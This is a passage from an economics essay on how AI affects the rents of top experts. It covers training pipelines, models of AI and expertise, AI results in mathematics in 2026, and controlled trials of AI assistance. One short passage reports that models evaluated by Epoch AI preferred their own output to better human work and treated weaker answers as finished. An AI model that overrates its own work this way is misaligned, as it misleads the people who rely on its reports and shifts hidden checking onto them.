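A firm may also underinvest in beginners because it expects to lose them. Zhang (2026), in *The Broken Job Ladder*, observes that training used to cost firms nothing extra because they needed juniors for routine work anyway. Once AI does that work more cheaply, hiring a junior becomes an investment in a future senior employee. A rival can poach that employee after the firm has paid for the training, and a manager focused mainly on the next few years has little reason to pay for it. In Zhang's model, both problems lead firms to hire too few juniors,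 and the number of senior experts gradually falls.

### How scarcity can spread automation upwards

A shortage of senior experts would raise their pay, but it would also give firms a reason to automate senior work. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) uses career histories from LinkedIn to study how skills learned in one occupation carry over to another. A financial analyst, for instance, may learn skills that are later useful in financial management. In Gaur's model, automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the career ladder. If fewer people become analysts, experienced managers become scarcer and more expensive, and firms may then find it worth buying a machine that was previously too expensive to replace them.

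Young people can also respond by starting in a different occupation. Many occupations teach skills useful in more than one later job, and Gaur finds that changes in which jobs people take first reduce the effect of automation on relative pay. If future managers can learn their skills in roles that AI has not taken over, the shortage of experts will be smaller than one would expect from the loss of traditional entry-level jobs.

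Any shortage would also take a long time to develop. Suppose a field has 3,000 experts, each of whom trained for ten years and then works for another 30. It needs 100 beginners a year to keep its numbers steady. If only 80 start each year from now on, the number of experts stays the same for a decade. Ten years after that, there are still 2,800, and the number reaches its new level of 2,400 only 40 years from now. With a demand elasticity of 2, a fall of that size would eventually raise the experts' fees by about 12 percent. Experts near retirement would hardly benefit, and the argument assumes that AI will still be unable to do the senior work decades from now.

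### Can AI train experts faster?

AI could offset much of this loss if it shortened the training. Suppose AI cuts training in the same field from ten years to five, and people still retire at the same age. Each expert then works for 35 years, so 80 beginners a year would sustain 2,800 experts. The benefit would also arrive before the shortage, because people already in training would qualify early.

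*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a study by Gaessler and Piezunka, which found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Most of the gains went to lower-rated players, while players at world-champion level did not improve. If AI has the same effect in other fields, more people will come close to the level of top experts, whose rents will shrink. That may not happen, because an AI assistant can do a beginner's work outright, whereas someone training against a chess computer still has to work out the moves.

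The design of an AI tool can affect how much people learn while using it. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school mathematics students, an ordinary version of ChatGPT raised grades on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered grades on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without the loss on the exam. Even established experts may lose skill if they stop practising. After doctors began using AI in colonoscopies, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4 percent before.

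The same AI tool can affect people's learning differently. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, some juniors seemed to learn faster with AI while others seemed to learn less. Whether a field's top experts become scarcer depends largely on which beginners fall behind. If AI mainly holds back those who would never have reached the top, it will reduce the number of competent practitioners but not the number of exceptional ones.

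Yao investigated this using data from 2018 to 2025 on 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers solve problems and compete for ratings. Some of them also appeared on the rosters of two elite competitions, one for university students and one for school students, that ban AI in both the qualifying and final rounds. Yao could not observe AI use directly, and instead measured a pattern of practice that AI would tend to produce, in which users solve more problems on the first attempt and spend less time on quick rounds of debugging.

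Among users not on the rosters, those with a stronger AI-like pattern improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release. A pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6 percent of the average gain. Among users on the rosters, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. At the university competition, among teams whose members had taken up programming in the AI era, those whose members had shifted further towards AI-like practice scored higher, although this result was only borderline significant.

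In Yao's interpretation, some learners use AI to avoid practice, others use it to practise better, and the AI-free qualifying rounds select the second group. The evidence is only suggestive. Many things besides AI can lead programmers to solve more problems at the first attempt, and the shift towards AI-like practice did not coincide closely with the release of ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant. The measured slowdown is also small.

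If Yao is right, AI could affect coding and chess in opposite ways. Chess computers helped weaker players catch up, which makes the best easier to replace. AI coding tools may slow down ordinary learners without harming the most capable ones, which would leave the next-best solver further behind the best. Employers and teachers can partly influence which of these happens, since students who received hints avoided the drop in later exam scores seen among students who got answers from ChatGPT.

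## What happens to the rent as AI approaches the best experts?

The next-best solver can also be the AI itself. As the AI improves, a top expert may produce as much as before while the rent shrinks, disappears or passes to someone else. This can happen in Cunningham's recipe model because profit depends on the gap between the best and second-best methods.

Suppose an expert's method yields 10 units of output per worker and the next-best method yields 6. The expert hires 100 workers. A competitor using the next-best method could offer them up to 6 each, so the expert has to pay 6 and keeps 4 per worker, a total rent of 400. Now suppose someone introduces an AI with its own method.

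| Yield of the AI's method | Total output | Pay of the 100 workers | Rent | Who collects the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | The expert |
| 9 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | The expert |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Nobody |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 | Whoever controls the AI |

Until the AI overtakes the expert, output stays the same and the workers gain everything the expert loses. In the last row, the expert's method no longer earns the expert anything, but it still protects the workers' pay. Whoever controls the AI has to pay them 10 each, because the expert could otherwise hire them away.

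The last row also assumes that one company controls the AI. If two companies offered equally good AI, competition would push pay up to 12 and eliminate the rent. An expert might do better under such competition by improving on the AI's method. If anyone can use the AI at cost and an expert working with it reaches a yield of 14, the expert earns a rent of 2 per worker, or 200 in total.

To earn a rent of 400, an expert also needs knowledge that they can apply through other people's work, which Cunningham calls disembodied. Embodied knowledge, such as a surgeon's, improves only its owner's work, so the same gap of 4 would earn the surgeon only 4. An AI that learned a diagnostician's method could apply it to thousands of patients at once. A small lead over human diagnosticians could then be worth more to the AI's owner than a large lead ever was to the best human diagnosticians.

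### Sharing knowledge and creating it

In February 2026, Cunningham argued that AI was beginning to move from the middle rows of such a table to the last. Developers used to train language models mainly on human judgement, so these models, which he calls knowledge-sharing models, could pass on what experts know but rarely went beyond it. They reduce the rents of people who are paid for what they know, and he expects their heaviest users to be people who are early in their careers or working outside their own field. Asking such a model one question gets roughly the answer an expert would give, and further questions add little.

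Developers now also train models by testing their output directly, for instance by rewarding a model for writing a program that runs faster or a proof that passes a checker. These knowledge-creating models can go beyond what any person knows. Using billions of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on a single problem can be worthwhile if the solution is widely useful.

While it makes sense to sell old knowledge to everyone, new knowledge is worth most to a sole owner. Cunningham therefore expects AI companies to use some discoveries themselves or license them to partners instead of offering everyone the means to make them. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that licensing and "outcome-based pricing" would be ways to share in the value AI creates in areas such as drug discovery.

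Cunningham presents the model as a sketch, and it leaves out how experts might respond. They could specialise in recognising which standard problem lies behind a messy case, but he suspects that most problems are versions of a few dozen deep ones and that a reasonably capable AI can already tell which. If so, AI companies would spend heavily on the deep problems and solve everyday versions cheaply. Experts could also move to questions on which the AI is further behind.

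### Moving to harder questions

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models that second response. It places questions along a line, and the answer to one in the middle is known. Nearby questions have similar answers, and uncertainty about an answer grows in proportion to the question's distance *d* from the known one.

Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer. An exact answer is worth 1, and theirs, at a distance *d*, is worth 1 − *d*/*q* on average. Beyond a distance of *q*, a guess does more harm than good, so they don't answer. Geniuses work out the exact answer from scratch, but the effort grows with the square of the distance, so they produce 1 − η*d*², where a lower η means a more efficient genius. AI geniuses work the same way, with a higher η. The table uses *q* = 0.4, with η = 2 for human geniuses and 3 for AI.

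| Distance from known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius | Human's lead over routine worker | Human's lead over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Before AI, a manager with few geniuses should send them to questions at a distance of 0.4, just where routine workers have to give up, because geniuses add the most there. A routine worker does nearly as well at 0.1, and although only a genius can answer at 0.5, finding the answer uses up half its value. The best distance is 0.4 whenever η is at most 1/(2*q*²), which is 3.125 here. Less efficient geniuses, with a higher η, should start at slightly less than 0.4.

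Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI geniuses are unlimited in number and that firms at first leave routine workers where they are. AI then answers the moderately hard questions and some that previously went unanswered. Human geniuses move to the furthest questions, because their lead over AI, (η_AI − η)*d*², grows with distance.

The model does not include wages, but the table indicates that the rent would fall. Before AI, a genius working at distance 0.4 added 0.68, since the alternative was no answer. With AI, the best place for a human genius is on harder questions, at distance 0.5, where the human produces 0.50, only 0.25 more than AI could. If the AI's η falls to 2.2, the lead at that distance drops to 0.05.

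In this model, AI cannot raise what a genius adds. A new solver can only improve the next-best answer, and geniuses would already be working on the more distant questions if those were more rewarding. In Ide and Talamàs's hierarchy, top experts gained because AI replaced expensive helpers. In this model, the manager knows in advance how hard each question is and sends it to the right person, so the genius has no helpers to replace and no easy cases to give up.

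AI displaces routine workers once firms reconsider who does what. The abstract of *Genius on Demand* warns of this if AI becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses, but the condition in the model is much weaker. AI displaces every routine worker if its η is at most 1/*q*², or 6.25 in the example, more than three times the human figure. It only has to produce something of value at the edge of what routine workers can answer. The condition is so weak partly because AI costs nothing to run in the model. On a question at a distance of 0.01, a routine worker produces 0.975 and AI almost 1, so even a small charge for AI could keep routine workers in such jobs.

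In the model, each answer is also useful only once. If the AI's answer at 0.4 became public knowledge, a question at 0.5 would be 0.1 from a known answer, and the human's lead there would fall from 0.25 to 0.01. Geniuses would then need new questions further out and somebody willing to pay for the answers.

### Who collects the rent?

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, replied that who gets paid depends both on how a person compares with a machine on a given task and on what remains scarce once AI is widespread. His answer builds on Ide and Talamàs's model and depends on whether compute or problems run out first and on whether AI can finish a case without a person.

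Suppose an AI solves 80 percent of cases, and an expert can solve every case and spends a fifth of a day on each referral. By the hierarchy formula, the expert supports 25 machines, and together they solve 25 cases a day.

| Regime | What is scarce | Income of compute owners | Income of problem owners | Income of expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More problems than compute can attempt | Compute | 20 | 0 | 5 |
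| Idle compute, autonomous AI | Problems | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Idle compute, AI needs a person on every case | Human time | 0 | 0 | Shared among workers, with small pay gaps |

In the first regime, everyone has work. People who know less than the AI handle cases with its help, and people who know more take the referrals. In the second, people who know less than the AI become unemployed, and what compute owners used to earn goes to the owners of the problems, such as a hospital with patients to diagnose or a company with a chemical process to improve.

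The best expert earns 5 whether compute or problems are scarce, because a case costs the team 0.8 either way. That money goes to the owner of the machine when compute is scarce and to the owner of the problem when problems are. The shift affects this expert only when too few problems remain to fill the day, because the problem owners can then take part of the 5 as well.

Labour receives all the income in the third regime, but top experts fare worst there. In the earlier example of AI that could only advise, the best expert earned just 1.33 a day.

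Garicano sees radiology as the current example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", yet demand for radiologists and their wages have reached record highs. Garicano attributes this to liability and the variety of real cases, which keep a person involved in every one. This may explain high pay across the profession, but the third regime implies that the best radiologists' lead over their colleagues narrows, and he gives no figures on whether it has.

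He also asks whether people would create more problems for AI to work on. Somebody has to turn a vague need into a task that AI can attempt, by specifying it, supplying data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. Suppose this work costs 0.3 per task. Since an attempt by the AI is worth 0.8, firms create tasks until compute becomes scarce, and compute then rents for the remaining 0.5. If the work costs 0.9, nobody creates new tasks and the owners of existing ones collect the 0.8. Garicano concludes that AI makes less knowledgeable people redundant only if AI works autonomously, compute exceeds the supply of problems, and new problems cost too much to create.

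Creating tasks could also be a source of rent. If an expert could prepare a task at a cost of 0.1 when everyone else's cost was 0.3, the expert would gain 0.2 per task. So an expert who no longer leads at answering questions might still earn rent by knowing which questions to ask.

### How far AI got in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether AI remains limited to the easier cases, because the problems are public and people have long failed to solve many of them. AI's contributions in 2025 were mostly modest. Google's AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of 67 problems and matched them on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

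At the start of 2026 the premise still looked sound. On 4 January Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college without a degree, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve one of Erdős's lesser problems, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. Ten days earlier they had announced a solution to another problem, then learned that Erdős had published one in 1977.

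That month The Decoder reported Terence Tao's observation that the more of the work AI did, the simpler the solution tended to be. Tao attributed this partly to selection, since autonomous systems suit long lists of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward solutions. Harder problems still took people and AI working together. He also warned against estimating success rates from announced solutions, because people rarely report failures.

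The pattern broke on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians generally believed it was true. The model disproved it using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had substantially improved the result and used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

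On 20 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The conjecture states that if a map built from polynomials is reversible near every point, the whole map is reversible. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with the work that led to the counterexample.

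The counterexample is a polynomial map that fits in three lines. It sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains why it was so hard to find. For a map of this size, about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel out, far more than one could expect to arrange by trial and error. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions but leaves the two-dimensional case open.

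In September, an internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Each carries a $1 million prize.

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, suggests that this is more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day by running several proof checkers on it.

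Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture in the theory of computation since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes the release. The determinant and the permanent are two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, and their formulas are nearly identical. A computer can find the determinant in a manageable number of additions and multiplications. The proofs establish that it can't do the same for the permanent.

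So in mathematics, the premise that AI handles only the easier cases stopped being true within a year. AI still fails on many less famous problems, including most of the conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, but the problems it fails on are no longer the ones people find hardest. An expert who follows the model in *Genius on Demand* and specialises in the most difficult questions cannot assume that AI is furthest behind on those questions.

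### What mathematicians still contribute

The first mathematicians to lose something were specialists in problems that had become easy for others. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because "once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore". Until May, hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models produced most of the new solutions. One prolific contributor, Wouter van Doorn, works for a customer service company and says AI supplied the main ideas in many of his recent papers. This is what Cunningham expects of AI that brings more people up to the level of the best, although some of these solutions were new.

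AI also limits what people will pay for a solution, and the limit is low. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, at least one of four systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that the computing cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. For problems like those seven, nobody has much reason to pay an expert more than the cost of running the AI and checking its proof.

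Some human guidance still mattered at the top. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article by Konstantin Kakaes that contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. This looks like the expert who reaches 14 with an AI that reaches 12 alone. But Alpöge works for Anthropic, so nobody can tell how much of his lead came from his skill rather than his access to the company's models and compute. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Other mathematicians are moving closer to that kind of access. Jacob Tsimerman announced in July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, that he was moving to an AI company.

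People can also contribute by supplying the problems. Erdős scattered his across more than a thousand papers, often in ambiguous wording. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collected them on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each. AI companies then realised that they could use the collection as a test. In May a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems from the collection, for a few hundred dollars each. The team had limited the search to problems that volunteers had already translated into formal logic. Bloom and the volunteers did the preparation that Garicano describes, but they gave it away, so it earned them no rent.

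Good problems may also run short. In September Tao wrote that AI was mining the stock of fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now attract enough AI effort to solve it before the original project has matured. This resembles Garicano's second regime, in which problems are scarce, but an open problem in mathematics usually has no owner who can charge for it. Researchers can preserve its value only by keeping quiet about it, and Tao fears that they will stop sharing promising directions.

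People still have work to do after a proof is found. Tao divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. He expects AI to speed up the first two most, so proofs would accumulate faster than people could take them through the other three. Proofs would go from scarce to abundant, while journals, prizes and hiring still reward those who prove something first.

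Tao thinks AI's explanations often spend too long on trivial steps and too little on the new idea. They can also be too smooth, without the awkward passages that show readers of a human proof where its author struggled. He proposes that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

The Riemann proof immediately showed how much of this work there could be. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", said Kevin Buzzard, a leading user of Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes what followed within ten days. A team at Anthropic rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines. One mathematician directed several AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation, and another wrote a readable 73-page account with Claude's help. About ninety people and their coding agents also examined a rival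 940-page proof that a mathematician had written without AI. They found 293 false statements and showed that the argument relied on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

AI is also helping with explanation and refereeing, although people decided what to explain and to whom. The mathematicians who directed this work did not need to be able to find the proof. So even if explanation is now the scarce stage, the best explainers and checkers probably lead the next best by less than the best provers used to.

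Tao also points out that editors and referees are mostly volunteers who receive little credit. Mathematicians have long earned much of their reward as reputation, which brings them jobs and prizes. McBurnett quotes two scholars at MIT, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, who compare this to a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive who can turn other metals into gold. When anyone can have gold, they argue, people have little reason to compete for it. They want recognition to go to teaching and synthesis instead. Tao likewise wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for helping others understand. If universities and funders agree, top mathematicians could keep much of their standing, but it would depend on what institutions choose to reward rather than on the scarcity of proofs.

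Some philosophers deny that AI has proved such theorems. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something people can share and gain insight from. Under this definition, mathematics will always need human understanding, but that doesn't help a mathematician whose client only needs to know whether a statement is true. The economist behind the blog Noahpinion expects most mathematicians to keep their jobs, partly because of tenure. He adds that people will have to understand the results and tell AI which mathematics they want done, and why.

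### Choosing experiments and finishing the job

Most research does not begin with a precisely stated problem. If AI can solve the problems that are precisely stated, expert rents might last longest in judgements about what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The study compared Opus 5.5 on each task with the best attempt from 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

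At that pace, AI would have matched the best of these experts less than four months before it reached 2.3 times their efficiency. Suppose a project costs $10,000 in compute when the expert chooses the experiments. An AI half as efficient needs $20,000, so the expert's judgement saves $10,000, and a laboratory would pay up to that much extra for it. Once the AI is as efficient as the expert, the laboratory would pay nothing extra. An AI 2.3 times as efficient needs only about $4,300, so the laboratory would lose money by following the expert's choices even if the expert worked for free. If progress is steady, the whole rent on this kind of judgement could disappear in the three months AI takes to go from half the expert's efficiency to equal efficiency.

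The expert might still improve on the AI's choices, but *TasteVal* did not measure this in the comparison. The 24 recruits also may not include the best people in the field. The tasks allowed many experiments with measurable results, so they resemble the problems that developers can train AI on most directly.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found much larger weaknesses on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. Epoch AI staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and none of six recent models met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

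An average of 82 percent may still leave a person with a lot of work, and the grades alone don't show how much. If a report takes an employee ten hours and she can bring the AI's draft up to standard in two, the AI has saved her eight hours. But if she has to redo the analysis to find the draft's mistakes, it has saved her almost no time.

They also don't show that top experts keep a rent. The models fell short of what an organisation expects of its ordinary staff, so a firm could hire any competent researcher to make up the difference. A top expert earns more than that researcher only if supplying what the models lack requires rare ability. That may be true of some of the weaknesses Epoch AI describes. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

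The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that bias will not refer its weaker answers to an expert, so someone who can recognize them has to review cases the AI has treated as finished. This keeps experts employed, but they spend their time on the checking that automation was supposed to spare them.

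## In controlled trials, does AI help the best workers or the weaker ones?

Researchers can test some of these predictions by giving AI to some workers and not to others, then comparing their work. In most such trials, the weaker workers gained more than the stronger ones. But very few participants were top experts, and AI could already do most of the tasks well.

### Three early studies in which the gap narrowed

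The idea that AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker workers comes mainly from three studies of models that are now obsolete. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied people who gave technical support to a software company's business customers. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and reports. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had consultants at Boston Consulting Group work on ideas for a new product.

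| Study | Participants | AI | Average effect | Weaker workers | Stronger workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Over 5,000 support agents | Assistant based on an early GPT model | 15% more problems solved per hour | About 30% more | Little gain in speed, slightly lower quality |
| Noy and Zhang | About 450 professionals | ChatGPT, early version | 40% less time, 18% higher quality | Faster and better | Faster, with similar quality |
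| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | GPT-4, 2023 version | 12% more tasks, 25% faster, better quality | Quality up 43% | Quality up 17% |

In the customer-support study, the company introduced the assistant in stages, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. This was not a randomised trial, so the comparison would overstate the benefit if the first teams to get the assistant were about to improve anyway.

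The assistant was trained on the most successful agents' conversations and suggested similar replies to everyone. Leigh (2026) reports in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that, with its help, an agent two months into the job did about as well as an unassisted agent with more than six months' experience. The best agents had little to learn from it because it was trained on their own methods. This is an early case of what Cunningham calls knowledge sharing.

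Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to a randomly chosen half of their participants for the second of two tasks. With it, those who had done badly on the first task caught up with the rest. Many participants submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, which narrows the gap because people who hand in text from the same model get similar marks.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also assigned AI at random, and used an earlier task done without AI to separate stronger consultants from weaker ones. The stronger consultants gained 17 percent and the weaker ones 43 percent. To see what this could mean for rents, suppose a stronger consultant's work is worth 6 and a weaker one's is worth 4. With AI, they are worth about 7.0 and 5.7. The stronger consultant produces more than before, but the lead has shrunk from 2 to 1.3.

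Studies in other settings have found the same pattern. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) cites a study by Liao and colleagues in which AI helped inexperienced online sales agents nearly six times as much as experienced ones. Leigh describes a randomised experiment in which Guillermo Cruces and colleagues gave nearly 1,200 adults a business problem to solve. Participants with more education did much better without AI, but the gap was about three-quarters smaller when participants used it.

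### When good workers got worse

The best customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba did worse with an AI assistant, so the effect was not just that weaker workers caught up. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial among agents who handle refunds, exchanges and late deliveries by text chat. Alibaba randomly gave some agents an assistant, built in 2023, that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Agents could send its messages, change them or ignore them. The control group kept the usual tools, including a searchable library of standard replies.

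On average, agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and received higher ratings, but their customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into five groups by their earlier customer ratings. The lower-rated agents improved the most. In the top group, ratings fell, and more customers were dissatisfied or came back with the same problem.

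The cause may be that agents handle several chats at once. When top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer's chat and replied more slowly in its later stages, and more customers contacted Alibaba again within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that had worked well. These agents' service got worse even though they were free to ignore the assistant. But they were the best-rated fifth of a fairly junior workforce doing standardised work, and this kind of disruption may fade as people get used to a tool.

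### When users have to judge the advice

Other studies found that AI widened gaps or did harm. Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly assigned 640 small-business owners in Kenya to receive either a GPT-4 business adviser, which they could consult through WhatsApp, or a standard business guide. The adviser had no significant effect on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial improved their results by about 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse.

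Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference came from which advice they chose to follow. A struggling owner can lose money by acting on a plausible but unsuitable suggestion, and nobody checks it first.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also included a task designed to be beyond GPT-4's ability. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes that changed how to interpret the figures. About 84 percent of those without AI reached the right answer, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI. This shows that professionals may trust a wrong answer, but the result is an average, so it doesn't show whether weaker consultants suffered more. Current models might well solve the same problem, in which case AI would help consultants with it.

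Dang and Nguyen attribute the conflicting results to the "judgement burden", the expertise a user needs to tell good AI output from bad. In the customer-support study, the company had trained the assistant on successful conversations, so its suggestions were usually safe to follow. The Kenyan owners had to judge for themselves which suggestions were good, and the weaker owners were worse at it.

Dang and Nguyen tested the idea in a first-year economics course at a British university, where a tutor checked AI-generated podcasts and study guides before students received them. The materials raised marks by an estimated 2.34 points out of 50, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the weakest fifth of students. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because no group received unchecked AI materials and any new study aid might have helped the weakest students most.

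The Alibaba trial fits Dang and Nguyen's explanation less well, because weaker agents there also had to decide which suggestions to use, and they still gained the most. If the explanation is right, the suggestions must have been good enough that these agents rarely chose badly.

Some direct evidence suggests that experts use AI differently from novices. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals as they worked with AI. Experts more often broke the task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically. Novices more often copied its answers or handed over the whole task. But the ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished. The study was small and had no comparison group working without AI.

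### Better patents, and perhaps better lawyers

Most trials measure what people produce with AI. That is what a client pays for if the AI is reliable. If someone has to catch the AI's mistakes, the client also depends on what people can do without it. In the three-month experiment with patent lawyers, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues measured performance both with and without AI (*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, 2026).

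Junghwan Park's Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), describes the experiment, which included 133 lawyers at 11 American firms that draft patents for Google. Researchers randomly chose 90 of the lawyers to receive an unreleased writing assistant called InFlow, while the other 43 worked without generative AI. Google updated InFlow several times during the trial and at one point switched it to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Lawyers with at least seven years' experience counted as senior.

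The lawyers drafted part of a patent for a fictional product after about ten days and again after about 90. At the end, they also corrected a draft full of planted errors, such as words like "essential" that needlessly narrow what a patent protects. None of them used AI for this second task. Attorneys from another firm graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

| Task | AI allowed | Lawyers who finished it (without access / with access) | Effect of access to AI, in standard deviations |
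|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | For those with access | 35 / 70 | +0.34 |
| Drafting, day 90 | For those with access | 31 / 67 | +0.38 |
| Correcting a draft, day 90 | For nobody | 29 / 62 | +0.32 |

An effect of 0.34 would move a lawyer up by about ten percentile points. Junior lawyers gained more than senior ones on the drafting tasks, but seniors gained more on the unaided correction task. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that seniors who had used AI outscored seniors in the control group by 0.45 standard deviations on that task. Juniors who had used AI did no better on average than other juniors, though more of them received either high or low scores, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*

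Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in written answers quoted in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He argues that only people who already understood the work well could turn AI's help into lasting skill. If so, AI would bring junior lawyers closer to senior ones in routine drafting but leave them further behind in finding errors. Seniors could then earn smaller rents from drafting and larger ones from reviewing drafts.

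The sample is too small to be sure of this. Only 24 juniors completed the correction task, and 7 of those were in the control group. By a rough calculation, chance alone could shift the estimate by about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction with groups this small, so the juniors' true gain could be as large as the seniors'. The evidence that AI improved the drafts is much stronger because it comes from about a hundred lawyers at each of two points in time.

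Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), allowed for up to 350 participants, and a sample that large would have made the comparison by seniority more reliable. Nordqvist adds in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (2026) that three months is too short to show effects on careers. Google also had an interest in the outcome, since it supplied the tool, paid for the study and employed all of Autor's co-authors.

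In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues asked 573 consultants to do data-science tasks outside their own field, choosing tasks that ChatGPT could not solve alone. They gave some of the consultants ChatGPT and training in how to use it. These consultants scored higher than the control group on all three tasks but still did worse than professional data scientists. Afterwards, they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT.

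This makes the data scientists' skills somewhat less scarce. ChatGPT makes a consultant a closer substitute for a data scientist, but only while the AI is available, since the consultant has learned nothing lasting. An employer who needs work only at the level these consultants reached no longer has to pay for a data scientist, while one who needs more still does.

### Stronger models, similar human work

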